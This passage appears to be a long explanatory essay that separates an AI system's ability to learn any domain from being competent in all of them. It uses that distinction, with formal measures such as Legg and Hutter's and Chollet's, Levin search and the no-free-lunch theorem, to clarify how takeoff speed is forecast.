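# Learning anything versus learning everything quickly: defining general learning ability in AI and using it in takeoff forecasts

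## What the two claims are and why forecasters need to separate them

General learning ability is the capacity to become good at any new activity. It matters in artificial intelligence (AI) because a machine with that capacity could take up any kind of work, and because many forecasts of AI progress measure time from the arrival of such a machine. But people call an AI system "general" for several different reasons, which lead to different forecasts.

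A bright eighteen-year-old who has just left school could become a lawyer, a plumber or a programmer, though she is none of these yet. If she chooses law, she will spend some years on it before a client should trust her with a contract. She certainly can't become all three by next month, and nobody thinks she is less intelligent because of that.

When her teachers say she could do anything, they mean that she can learn any field she chooses. They don't mean that she would learn every field fast, with a few weeks each for law, plumbing and programming, and they certainly don't mean that she is already good at all of them. Someone can have one of these properties without the others. An old craftsman who has mastered a dozen trades but can no longer remember new things is competent at far more than the school leaver, though he can learn far less.

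### The basic terms

A domain is a field of activity with its own skills and standard of success, such as contract law, plumbing or chip design. Competence is how well a system performs in a domain now. Learning ability is how far and how fast its competence rises with experience. A system's reach is the set of domains in which it could become competent, given enough time and resources, and its breadth is the number of domains in which it is competent at the same time. The school leaver, for example, has a wide reach but almost no breadth.

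Everyday talk about intelligence runs these together. The engineer Eric Drexler, whom the online essay *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* quotes at length, points out that people call a child intelligent for her capacity to learn and an expert intelligent for what she can already do. The essay's own example is chess. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, has played for several hours a day since he was five, and he would crush an amateur while blindfolded. Most of that gap is practice. Set him beside people who have practised as much as he has and the differences shrink a good deal, though they don't vanish. A mouse, on the other hand, could not learn chess however long it tried, and that is a limit on reach. (The essay also proposes that learning ability varies rather little between healthy people. That is a more doubtful claim, and the distinction doesn't depend on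 it.)

Today's leading AI systems are large language models, programs that produce text, computer code and other output, and that can act as agents by operating software. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. The model learns during training, when the developer's software adjusts the weights, first so that the model predicts huge quantities of existing text. Later training often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score, and has its weights shifted towards whatever scored well. The weights normally stay fixed during deployment, the period after release when people use the model.

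A deployed model can still learn through in-context learning, which means learning from material in its working input without any change to its weights. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent has to answer forty questions about a database whose tables have cryptic names and whose prices are in cents for some products and dollars for others. An agent that learns will work out these quirks early and need fewer queries later. Halfway through, the tables change, and the agent has to discard what is no longer true.

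Continual learning is more demanding because it goes on after deployment, and the system must keep what it learns without losing earlier skills. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, distinguishes between learning stored in the weights and learning stored outside the model in notes, memories and saved procedures. The definition mentions earlier skills because research in 1989 showed that training a neural network on one thing after another could overwrite what it had learned before, a problem now known as catastrophic forgetting. This matters in the school leaver's case because a machine that forgot law when it learned plumbing could be able to learn any domain and still never be competent in more than one at a time.

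How fast a system learns a domain depends on how much practice it needs and how long each piece of practice takes. Sample efficiency is how much a system learns from a given amount of data or practice. People are fairly sample-efficient, and *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* mentions learning to drive in a few dozen hours and learning the ropes at a new job. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, needed about a hundred million games to reach Lee's level, according to *Two explanations for variation in human abilities*. Lee has played about 50,000, so the program used some two thousand times as much practice. It could still beat him because a computer can play Go against itself around the clock. Practice is slower in plumbing and litigation, since pipes have to be fitted and a court case can take months to show whether the strategy was any good.

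Superintelligence, finally, is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all domains. The definition covers competence and breadth but not learning ability, though learning ability may well be how a system becomes superintelligent.

### What current models can do and how much they still learn

The leading models of late 2026 are competent at a very wide range of tasks, mostly because of their training. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest model designed three working electronic devices from scratch, solved two open problems in black-hole physics and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents its competing models as suited to professional work, coding and computer use. This competence is uneven. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes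 Anthropic's own assessment of a biology exercise, in which the model was highly capable at literature review and computational analysis but a poor judge of what was new. Learning after training is much weaker, at least in the systems that researchers have measured. Asawa and colleagues tested each system with and without its experience of earlier problems, and the best one achieved 25.4% of the improvement available to it. It kept the whole history in its working input, which worked better than most of the purpose-built memory tools. In *Continual Learning Exam*, each task has five levels, and an agent must pass one to reach the next. The best system passed 47.7% of levels. Feedback and a second attempt added a median of 5.3 percentage points across the systems tested, but that gain combines learning with the benefit of another try. Both benchmarks used models older than Fable 5.2 and kept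 their weights fixed, so neither shows what a system could do if it continued training on the job.

### Takeoff, and where it starts and ends

Takeoff is the period between AI of roughly human generality and superintelligence, and takeoff speed is how long that period lasts. The classic treatment is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 6* sets out, Bostrom distinguishes three speeds:

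- a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days;
- a moderate takeoff lasts months or years;
- a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries.

The speeds matter because they determine how anyone can respond. A government can pass laws and build new institutions over decades, but it can do very little in a few days that it hasn't already prepared.

Bostrom also offers a simple equation for what drives the speed:

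rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If AI starts contributing to the effort, optimization power grows and progress speeds up, unless recalcitrance rises at the same pace. But the equation represents intelligence as a single quantity, and a forecaster can't place the school leaver and the old craftsman on one scale without first deciding whether it measures what they can learn or what they can do.

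The starting point has the same problem. *What are AGI and superintelligence?* gives two reasons why "human level" is a poor marker. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the usual name for AI of human generality.) First, people differ enormously in how well they do any kind of mental work, so there is no single human level. Second, ability has many dimensions, and an AI that reaches the human range in some will already be far beyond it in others. *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, from the online companion to a book on AI risk, mostly avoids the term AGI for similar reasons. It notes that chess programs did not reach human level on any exact day, but had clearly passed it by the time they could easily beat the world champion.

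Acceleration may also begin before the marker is reached. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that AI is already speeding up AI research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to three.

The end point is no better defined. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* distinguishes superhuman AI, which may be only mildly better than the best individuals, from superintelligence, with which even whole groups of people can't compete. Bostrom's chapter has a further threshold, "strong superintelligence", which exceeds the combined ability of human civilization. The end point also depends on which humans the AI is compared with. Humanity as it stood in 2014 is a fixed baseline, but a baseline of humanity with the best AI tools of the day rises as those tools improve, so a system could improve rapidly for years without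 clearly surpassing it.

Even if forecasters agree on when a takeoff starts and ends, they might not agree on the label. Suppose the world economy doubles in sixteen years, then in eight, then four, then two. That takes thirty years, and most of the growth comes in the last six. Someone who pictures AGI as a single invention will want to know when to start counting, while someone who pictures a long acceleration may find that question rather artificial.

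Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI forecasting, calls both "AGI" and "superintelligence" very slippery and, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, prefers to measure takeoff by its effects in the world. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year once AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. On the fast view, AI that improves AI becomes vastly superhuman within months, and centuries' worth of technology follows in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the feedback loop also needs machines to take over the physical work of making chips and the rest of AI's supply chain, so it builds more gradually, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff at all. Her "slow" would be "moderate" on Bostrom's scale, so a forecast of "slow"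 takeoff is hard to interpret without a number.

Cotra's yardstick works well for defining how capable a superintelligence must be, but less well for defining when takeoff starts. An AI that can do the work of every scientist in half a dozen industries is already fairly broad, and a system that could learn those jobs but hadn't yet done so would not count as the start by her measure.

### Two dates

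The forecaster's problem is easiest to see with three dates. Let L be the date when some system can first learn any domain, E the date when some system is first expert in every domain, and S the date of superintelligence. If L comes first and the clock starts there, then

takeoff = (E − L) + (S − E)

The first term is the time from being able to learn everything to having learned it. The second is the time from expert level to far beyond it.

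Suppose L is 1 January 2028, E is 1 January 2031 and S comes five days after E. A forecaster who measures takeoff from L reports three years and five days, which is moderate in Bostrom's terms, while one who measures it from E reports five days, which is fast. The two agree about every event. But a minister who hears only "five days" might conclude that there will be no time to act once general AI exists, when in this example there are three years.

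If a forecaster assumes that a system able to learn anything is already expert at everything, then E equals L, the first term is zero, and the takeoff is fast by definition, without any evidence about learning. *What are AGI and superintelligence?* requires "full" AGI both to perform essentially all mental tasks at top expert level and to acquire new skills, so a takeoff measured from full AGI can't start until the later of the two dates. A weaker definition can also make takeoff look slower. Cotra notes that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to have a milder kind in mind, which makes the wait from AGI to superintelligence look longer.

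There is a reasonable argument that the two dates will be close together. The school leaver has one brain and one working life, but software can run in many copies. One copy could study law while another studied plumbing, and *What are AGI and superintelligence?* adds that developers can copy any expertise a system acquires and merge the skills of separate neural networks. If that works well, E might follow L by weeks. This argument concerns the length of the gap, and it depends on things a forecaster can try to estimate: how many domains there are, how much practice each needs, how much computing power is available, and whether the merged system keeps all its skills.

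It is also uncertain whether L comes first. Current models gained their breadth in training and learn relatively little afterwards. If developers continue this way, they might produce a system that is expert in every established field but slow to master anything its training left out. Its expertise would include AI research, so it might soon help build a better learner. A forecast that gives only one date for "AGI" can't show this order of events.

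## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

"This system can learn anything" is hard to test because it specifies neither a level of performance nor a time limit for reaching it. To make the claim testable, let T(d) be the time a system needs to reach a set standard in domain d within a set learning budget. The standard is the level of performance that counts as competent, such as that of a median professional or a top expert. The learning budget is the time, data, computing power and human help the system may use to get there. If the system never reaches the standard, T(d) is infinite.

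Suppose the school leaver would need six years to reach the standard of a newly qualified practitioner in law, four in plumbing and three in programming. All three figures would be higher if the standard were that of a top expert, perhaps infinite in a field she has no gift for. They would also be higher if she had no teachers. T(d) therefore depends on the standard and the budget as well as the learner, and a figure for it means very little unless both are stated.

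### Four claims about T(d)

Someone who calls a system general may be making any of four claims.

| Claim | Condition | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | T(d) is finite for each d | Pick any domain, and the system will get there eventually |
| Speed | T(d) ≤ B for every d, with a single bound B | Pick any domain, and the system will get there by time B |
| Breadth gained by learning | By time B the system meets the standard in every d at once | The system has learned all the domains and still has all the skills |
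| Competence from the start | T(d) = 0 for every d | The system already meets the standard everywhere |

Each claim implies the ones above it in the table, but the reverse doesn't hold in general. The school leaver has reach over her three trades, and she has speed with a bound of six years, the time she needs to learn law, the slowest of them. But if she spends those six years learning law, she still won't be able to fix a boiler. To hold all three trades she would need thirteen years, learning them one after another, and she would have to keep up her law while she learned the others. Three copies of a program could learn all three in six years, one trade each, if somebody could then combine what the copies had learned.

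If the list of domains is finite, reach already gives a common bound, namely the largest T(d) on the list. Anyone who grants that a system could learn each of 800 occupations has therefore granted that some fixed time is enough for any of them. They can still dispute how long that time is (it could be six weeks or six centuries) and whether the system can hold all the skills at once. A system can have reach without a common bound only if the list is endless. For example, in an endless series of ever larger board games, the hundredth might take a hundred years to master and the thousandth a thousand. A learner could master any one of them, but no single deadline would be long enough for every game.

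A claim of speed is also easier to refute than a claim of reach, because it is false if even one domain takes longer than B. A claim of reach sets no time limit, so it can hardly be refuted at all. If a system still can't do plumbing after ten years, its defenders can always say it needs more time.

### How little reach promises

In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin published a method, now known as universal search, that can solve any problem in a large class but is almost useless in practice. Someone who has two programs and doesn't know which will solve a problem sooner can run both at half speed and stop when either finishes. The introductory guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* explains that this takes at most twice as long as running the faster program alone. Levin's method does the same with every possible program.

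There are infinitely many programs, so they can't all get equal shares of the computer's time. As Hutter explains in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002), a program l bits long gets a share of 2^(−l), so each extra bit halves it. Most programs print nonsense or never stop, so the search checks every output and throws away the wrong ones. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives a version that works in rounds, for a machine that does one thing at a time. In a round of length 8, each one-bit program runs for up to four steps, each two-bit program for up to two and each three-bit program for one. If no program has solved the problem, the next round is twice as long, so each of these programs gets twice as many steps and four-bit programs run for the first time.

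The search eventually reaches any program that works. Its total time is at most 2^l times the time needed to run that program and check its answer, where l is the program's length in bits. Suppose a 50-bit program, only about as long as six characters of ordinary text, solves a problem and checks the answer in one second. The search gives this program such a small share of the computer's time that it would need about 2^50 seconds, or some 36 million years, to run it for that one second. If the program were ten bits longer, the wait would be over 36 billion years.

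Computer scientists still call this search optimal in a technical sense, because the factor 2^l depends on the program, not the size of the problem. As problems get bigger, the search therefore slows down no faster than the best program does. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* states the same guarantee but warns that the constant factor may be huge. Hutter reduced the multiplier on running time to five for programs that provably solve the problem within a provable time. But his method has to search through possible proofs, and the fixed time this adds more than doubles with each extra bit of proof length.

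Universal search also needs a quick way to check answers, so it can't learn every subject. It could find the factors of a number, because anyone can check them by multiplying, but it couldn't learn contract law, where a court may take years to decide whether a clause holds. For the problems it does cover, T(d) is finite whenever a solution exists, but nobody thinks that takeoff began when universal search was published in 1973.

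This is awkward for a definition that covers only what a learner can eventually learn, not how quickly. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competencies in any domain "given sufficient time and information". Thirty-six million years may well be sufficient time. Bakshi describes the definition as a blend of two older ones, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter and by François Chollet, but both of those rate a learner lower for being slow.

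### Legg and Hutter's single score

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) ask whether an agent must handle a task immediately, after a short period of learning, or only eventually. They argue that immediate success depends on experience, while eventual success may take very little intelligence, since an agent can get there by trying a vast number of solutions. They conclude that intelligence is the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows.

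Their formula for it is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E

and the terms are as follows.

- π is the agent, meaning anything that looks at the history so far and chooses the next action.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a job. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
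- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ over all time, so it is at most 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment, which halves with every extra bit. Simple environments count for most.
- Υ(π), the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights reflect Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that fits the same four numbers but continues with 58, and they think an intelligent agent should bet on the simpler rule. Giving simple environments more weight rewards agents that make such bets.

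Learning speed affects the measure through V. Suppose one agent soon finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another earns 0.2 a round for 80 rounds as it explores, and 1.0 a round after that. After 100 rounds the first leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the explorer leads by 936 to about 900. Which agent is better depends on how much later rewards count. Discounting later rewards at a fixed rate would settle this, but each rate gives a different definition, and Legg and Hutter wanted only one. They instead capped the total reward in each environment at 1. Each environment then has its own schedule of rewards, and a slow learner misses the rewards available while it is still learning.

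Very different agents can have the same Υ. Suppose every environment offers a maximum reward of 1/2 in the first year, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. The first agent performs at half the maximum from the first day and never improves, so it collects 1/2. The second earns nothing for a year while it learns and is perfect from then on, so it collects 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is also 1/2. The third is perfect from the first day in environments that carry half the total weight and earns nothing in the rest, so it gets the same score as the other two. But if the standard is near-perfect performance, T(d) is infinite in every domain for the first agent, one year in every domain for the second, and zero in some domains and infinite in others for the third. Υ combines reach, speed and final level into one number, and a forecaster can't recover them from it.

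There are other reasons not to use the measure as a gauge. Chess has a small weight because it takes many bits to describe, so Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, scores below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. Contract law would presumably have almost no weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. No program can compute K exactly, either. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accept that a computer can only approximate the score and that turning it into a practical test isn't straightforward.

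### Learning efficiently and learning fast

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objects to judging a system by its skill at all, because with enough built-in knowledge or training data, developers can make a program good at almost any one task without making it any better at learning the next. He instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how far it had to go beyond that practice.

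In his formal version, a learning system practises a task and produces a "skill program", a frozen piece of software that then faces new situations from the same task on its own. In a video game, for example, it might have to play levels that never came up in practice. The skill program counts as having solved a task if it scores above that task's threshold, which is the same thing as the standard. A system's "scope" is the set of tasks that somebody values and that the system can learn to their thresholds, so scope is close to reach.

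The score for each task is, roughly,

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over the scope, with each task weighted by its value. Chollet measures priors and experience as information, in proportion to the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Priors are the part of the solution that is already in the system at the start. Experience is the relevant and new information that the system receives as it practises. Generalization difficulty is how much one would have to change the simplest program that handles the practice situations before it could handle the test. If practice covers everything that comes up later, the difficulty is zero and the task earns no credit.

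Suppose two systems each have priors of 0.2 on a task whose generalization difficulty is 0.6. One learns everything it needs from the first ten examples, which gives it an experience of 0.2. The other needs ninety more of the same kind, which brings its experience to 0.6. If both reach the same skill, their scores are proportional to difficulty divided by the sum of priors and experience, which is 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 for the first and 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75 for the second. Showing the first system the other ninety examples wouldn't lower its score, since they contain nothing new for it. A system that reaches the threshold only some of the time scores less than one that always does.

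Chollet's measure of learning ability seems a good one for judging progress in research. But T(d) measures elapsed time, which Chollet's measure leaves out. AlphaGo's hundred million practice games would probably lower its score a lot, even though a computer could get through them quickly. A robot apprentice might learn a great deal from every plumbing job and still take years to qualify if the jobs came in one at a time. So a forecaster can't infer a short T(d) from a high score without knowing how quickly the system can get experience.

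Chollet's set-up also leaves out breadth. To keep things simple, he has the system start each new task from a blank state, with only its built-in knowledge, though he notes that the set-up could be extended to lifelong learning. Without that extension, a system that forgot all its law while learning plumbing would score no lower than one that remembered it.

### What a system can learn and what it can do

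In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) calls the two properties "general learning" and "universal competence", and thinks the usual definitions of superintelligence confuse them. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man", and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is similar. Both definitions require competence, so they exclude a machine that could learn everything but hasn't started learning.

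In a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler explains why the distinction matters more for software than for people. A person who can work but no longer learn, like the old craftsman, is an exception, but developers routinely release software in that state and do the learning separately, with experience pooled from many copies. The program that learns may therefore be different from the one that works. Drexler equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and a company's whole set of development tools could have that ability even if no single program did. Anyone who quotes a T(d) should therefore say whether "the system" means the program that learns, the program that works or the whole set of tools.

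Drexler also doubts that one learner could sensibly train on everything. He sees organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots as separate tasks, with no clear single thing to reward. Language models have weakened this objection considerably, since predicting text turned out to be a single objective that teaches both chemistry and Greek, though not robot control. But the objection still has some force against the idea that a system could gain breadth by learning after release, because someone has to decide what the system practises next and what counts as doing it well.

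*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI by competence. An AI system qualifies if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper's test covers ten equally weighted abilities, drawn from a theory that underlies many human intelligence tests: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both got 0% for storing long-term memories, the part of the test that covers continual learning.

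The profile is more informative than the total. A model could score 90%, with full marks for everything else, and still resemble the old craftsman. A model that scored 100% would be more like the school leaver than a lawyer, because Hendrycks and colleagues test basic abilities and deliberately leave out the specialised know-how that people get paid for. They describe their target as human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI. Even if a model got full marks, we still wouldn't know its T(contract law).

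*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing definitions by whether the AI can do tasks straight away or can learn to do them, and by which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. Its own definition is based on learning. A system with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. The proposed measure is how quickly the system acquires new skills.

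Their main reason for preferring learning is practical. Checking that a system can do everything would take an endless list of tests, whereas anyone can time how long a learner takes to learn a new task. This is a good argument for timing learners, but timing a sample of tasks gives an average, and a claim about every domain depends on the slowest one. A system that could learn nineteen trades in a week each but needed forty years for the twentieth would look very quick in most samples.

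Goldfeder and colleagues also don't name a speed that a system must reach. Their definition is therefore about what a system can learn to do to a demanding standard, with speed as a matter of degree. They don't want breadth at all. In their view, the AI that folds proteins shouldn't also fold the laundry, because a system with limited resources does better if it specialises.

They are rather hard on the alternatives. They call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible, arguing that no finite system could be strong in every computable environment. They base this on the no-free-lunch theorem, which limits what any single learning method can achieve across all possible problems. But the formula is a scale, not a pass mark, so it can rank agents even if none of them gets near the top.

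### A superintelligent fifteen-year-old

In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who later founded Safe Superintelligence, said that the terms "AGI" and "pre-training" have misled people. "AGI" caught on as a response to "narrow AI", such as chess programs that could do nothing else, so it came to mean an AI that can do everything. Pre-training, the text-prediction stage of a model's training, reinforced that idea because more of it made models better at nearly everything at once. Sutskever said this definition of AGI demands too much, because a human being would not meet it. People have a foundation of skills, but they lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning.

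Sutskever said that if his company succeeded, he might produce a "superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go". It would be a great student that didn't know very much yet. People would deploy it as a programmer or a doctor, and it would learn on the job by trial and error. Patel said that the OpenAI charter, as he remembered it, defines AGI as something that can do every job a human can. He asked whether Sutskever was instead proposing a mind that can *learn* to do every job, and calling that superintelligence. Sutskever said yes.

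This is an unusual use of the word. By the ordinary definition, the fifteen-year-old wouldn't be superintelligent on its first day at the hospital, when any working doctor would know more medicine. In terms of T(d), Sutskever is claiming that it could learn every job, and learn quickly, but he is explicitly not claiming that it would be competent from the start.

Patel then described two ways such a learner could become far more powerful. In the first, it becomes at least as good as Sutskever at machine-learning research, and so the learning algorithm becomes more and more superhuman. In the second, that never happens, but copies of one model spread through the economy, each learns a different job, and the model combines what they have learned. It could then do every job, which no human can, since people can't merge their minds. Patel thought such a model would be functionally superintelligent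 even though its software had never improved itself.

The two routes depend on different values of T(d). If the learner improves itself through research, the outcome depends mostly on how long it takes to master AI research, and hardly at all on how long it would take to learn plumbing. The merged model can't be complete until the slowest job has been learned, and it must also keep every skill when the copies combine. Even then, it might only be as good as an ordinary professional at each job. No person could match it at every job, but a top surgeon might still be better at surgery, so whether it counts as superintelligent depends on the standard.

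When Patel asked whether he expected broad deployment to lead to an intelligence explosion, Sutskever answered in terms of economic growth. He thought rapid growth was likely, and very rapid growth quite possible for some time. He reasoned that once there are many copies of an AI that can learn jobs quickly, there will be strong pressure to put them to work, unless regulation prevents it. But he also said that the world is very big and that a lot of it moves at a different speed. He expected countries with friendlier rules to grow faster, and found it hard to predict how fast any of this would happen.

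Sutskever later gave a reason to doubt that one AI would end up doing everything. He expects competition to produce specialists, with one company's AI much better at some complicated area of business and another's really good at litigation. Patel asked whether this contradicted the idea of a human-like learner, which could learn all of these. Sutskever replied that the learner could, but that somebody else would already have used a huge amount of computing power and experience to become phenomenal at litigation, and a latecomer might not want to start. Patel pointed out that if one company got the learner first, it could put copies to work on every job in the economy, and Sutskever granted that this was a valid argument. They were arguing about whether any one company would have its AI learn all these jobs, and neither questioned the AI's ability to learn them.

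Sutskever also forecast 5 to 20 years, which means between late 2030 and late 2045. But Patel had mentioned two events in his question: a system that can learn as well as a human, and the superhuman system that it later becomes. If Sutskever meant the human-like learner, his forecast is roughly a forecast of L, the date when a system can first learn any domain, and superintelligence comes later by some unstated amount. If he meant the superhuman system, L comes sooner. His answer doesn't make clear which he meant, so anyone who uses it as a date for superintelligence in a takeoff forecast should say that they have chosen that interpretation.

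### A sentence to fill in

A forecaster can avoid most of these ambiguities by filling in the blanks in one sentence:

> Starting from [version and date], [system] will reach [standard] in [any one domain / all domains at once] from [list] within [time], using no more than [data, computing power and human help], and will [keep / not necessarily keep] the skills it already had.

Here is the sentence filled in well, with invented figures:

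> Starting from the version released on 1 March 2027, system X will reach the level of a median qualified practitioner in any one of the 40 occupations on the attached list within 90 days, in at least nine attempts out of ten, using no more than 1,000 worked examples, $200,000 of computing power and 50 hours of a human teacher's time. It will still pass every test it passed before.

This is a claim about speed, with B equal to 90 days. A single occupation that regularly takes the system 100 days to learn would refute it. Changing "any one" to "all 40 at once" makes it a much stronger claim about breadth, and the forecaster then has to say whether the 90-day budget is for each occupation or for the whole list. Changing the 90 days to zero makes it a claim about competence from the start, so the forecaster should remove the examples and the teacher from it. The claim is definite enough for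 critics to dispute its details, and they may well think that 40 occupations are too few to count as general.

And here it is filled in badly:

> System X will be able to learn any task at a human level.

"Any task" could mean the 40 occupations or every environment that a computer can describe. "A human level" could mean the level of a weekend chess player or of Magnus Carlsen. "Will be able to" sets no deadline or budget, so if the system fails, its makers can always answer that it needed more time or data. Without such limits, Levin's search would also pass for any task with answers that a computer can check. It is also unclear whether the system must remember the first task once it has learned the second. Two people could therefore agree with this sentence even if one expects an expert in everything and the other expects the equivalent of a bright fifteen-year-old.

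## Deciding which domains "arbitrary" covers

People who say that a system can learn an arbitrary domain usually don't specify which class of domains they mean. There are four common candidates, listed here from widest to narrowest.

| Class | A task that the next class leaves out | What it means to be able to learn any task in the class |
|---|---|---|
| Every computable task, meaning anything a computer program could do | Predicting a series built to fool this very learner | No program can do it |
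| Every task that occurs in the physical world | Telling from a photograph of someone's retina whether they smoke | Nobody can list the tasks, so nobody can check |
| Every task that some human can learn | Reciting 100,000 digits of pi | The system could match the talents of all people put together |
| Every task of economic value | | The system could learn any job |

The first row rests on an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963. For any program that learns to predict a series of yeses and noes, someone can write a second program that runs the learner and outputs the opposite of each prediction. The resulting series is computable, since a program produces it, but the learner gets every item wrong however long it watches. Nobody has any use for such a series, but its existence means that no AI can learn every computable task. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026),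 in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, add that the second program needs only about as much computing time as the learner.

The physical world is a more sensible limit. Chollet uses "universality" to mean the ability to handle any task that a system "could practically" tackle in our universe. The word "practically" matters because some tasks in the physical world are infeasible. For example, a spy agency would pay a fortune to read messages protected by a modern cipher with a 256-bit key, but if the cipher has no hidden weakness, a machine that tried 10^18 keys a second would need more than 10^51 years. Breaking the cipher is a task in the physical world, so it falls into the second class. It also falls into the fourth if "economic value" is read literally, which is a good reason to read the term as work that people already get paid to do.

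The third class is demanding because it includes everything that *some* human can learn, which is more than any one person can learn, including the bright school leaver. For example, Yampolskiy (2021) points out in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* that only a tiny fraction of people can do cutting-edge research in quantum physics.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

People who doubt that any learner can be general often cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose a teacher labels the odd numbers from 1 to 8 "yes" and the even ones "no", and a learner then has to label 9 and 10. All four possible labellings of those two numbers are logically consistent with the first eight labels.

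| True labels of 9 and 10 | Learner A guesses yes, no | Learner B guesses no, yes | Learner C guesses yes, yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, no | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| no, yes | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| yes, yes | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| no, no | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Learner A's guesses follow the pattern and Learner B's go against it, yet both have the same average, as would a learner who guessed "no, no". More labelled numbers wouldn't help, because any two that remained unlabelled would still have four possible labellings. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) recounts the general version, which two researchers proved in the 1990s: across all possible yes-or-no problems, every learner averages 50% on the examples it hasn't seen.

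Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting argument applies even to a learner that tries to discover from earlier problems which kinds of pattern to expect. They imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed answer to every question it might face. Each day all the creatures face the same new question, and those with the wrong answer die. If the population starts with every possible combination of answers in equal numbers, the survivors of the first three days do no better than chance on the fourth. An AI that could choose among many algorithms would still have to learn which one to choose, so the theorem would apply to it too, contrary to Yampolskiy's suggestion.

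The theorem depends on the average in the bottom row, which counts all four labellings as equally likely. Suppose instead that the pattern continues 85% of the time and each of the other three labellings occurs 5% of the time. Learner A now averages 90% and Learner B averages 10%. Learner A does need to start with a preference for regular patterns, and Ebtekar and colleagues are right that no amount of data can justify the first such preference. But in a world with regularities, a learner with this preference will do well at many different things.

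Our world does seem to be regular in this way. Goldblum and colleagues measure regularity by compression, since a file with a pattern can be made shorter. Fewer than one in a million random strings of bits can be shortened by even 21 bits, which is less than three characters of text, while real datasets usually shrink a lot. They also took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, rearranged them as images and fed them to neural networks designed for vision. The tables had no spatial structure, but the networks still favoured the correct labels over random ones. So a preference for simple patterns that engineers built into a system for vision was also useful in unrelated domains.

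The theorem therefore rules out a learner that is good at every conceivable task, but it is a much weaker objection to learners for the three narrower classes. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) says the assumption that all observations are equally likely is absurd for any real situation.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that limited resources favour specialists. This is a fair point about breadth, but a system that can learn many domains doesn't have to learn them all at once. The school leaver, for example, can put all her energy into law because she isn't also training as a plumber.

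### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 two prominent figures in AI argued publicly over whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that it doesn't. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he thinks people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is itself highly specialised. He gave the example of chess, which people are terrible at compared with machines because they can't hold enough possible continuations in memory or work through them fast enough. He also cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers mastered calculus decades ago while robots still can't do what a cat can.

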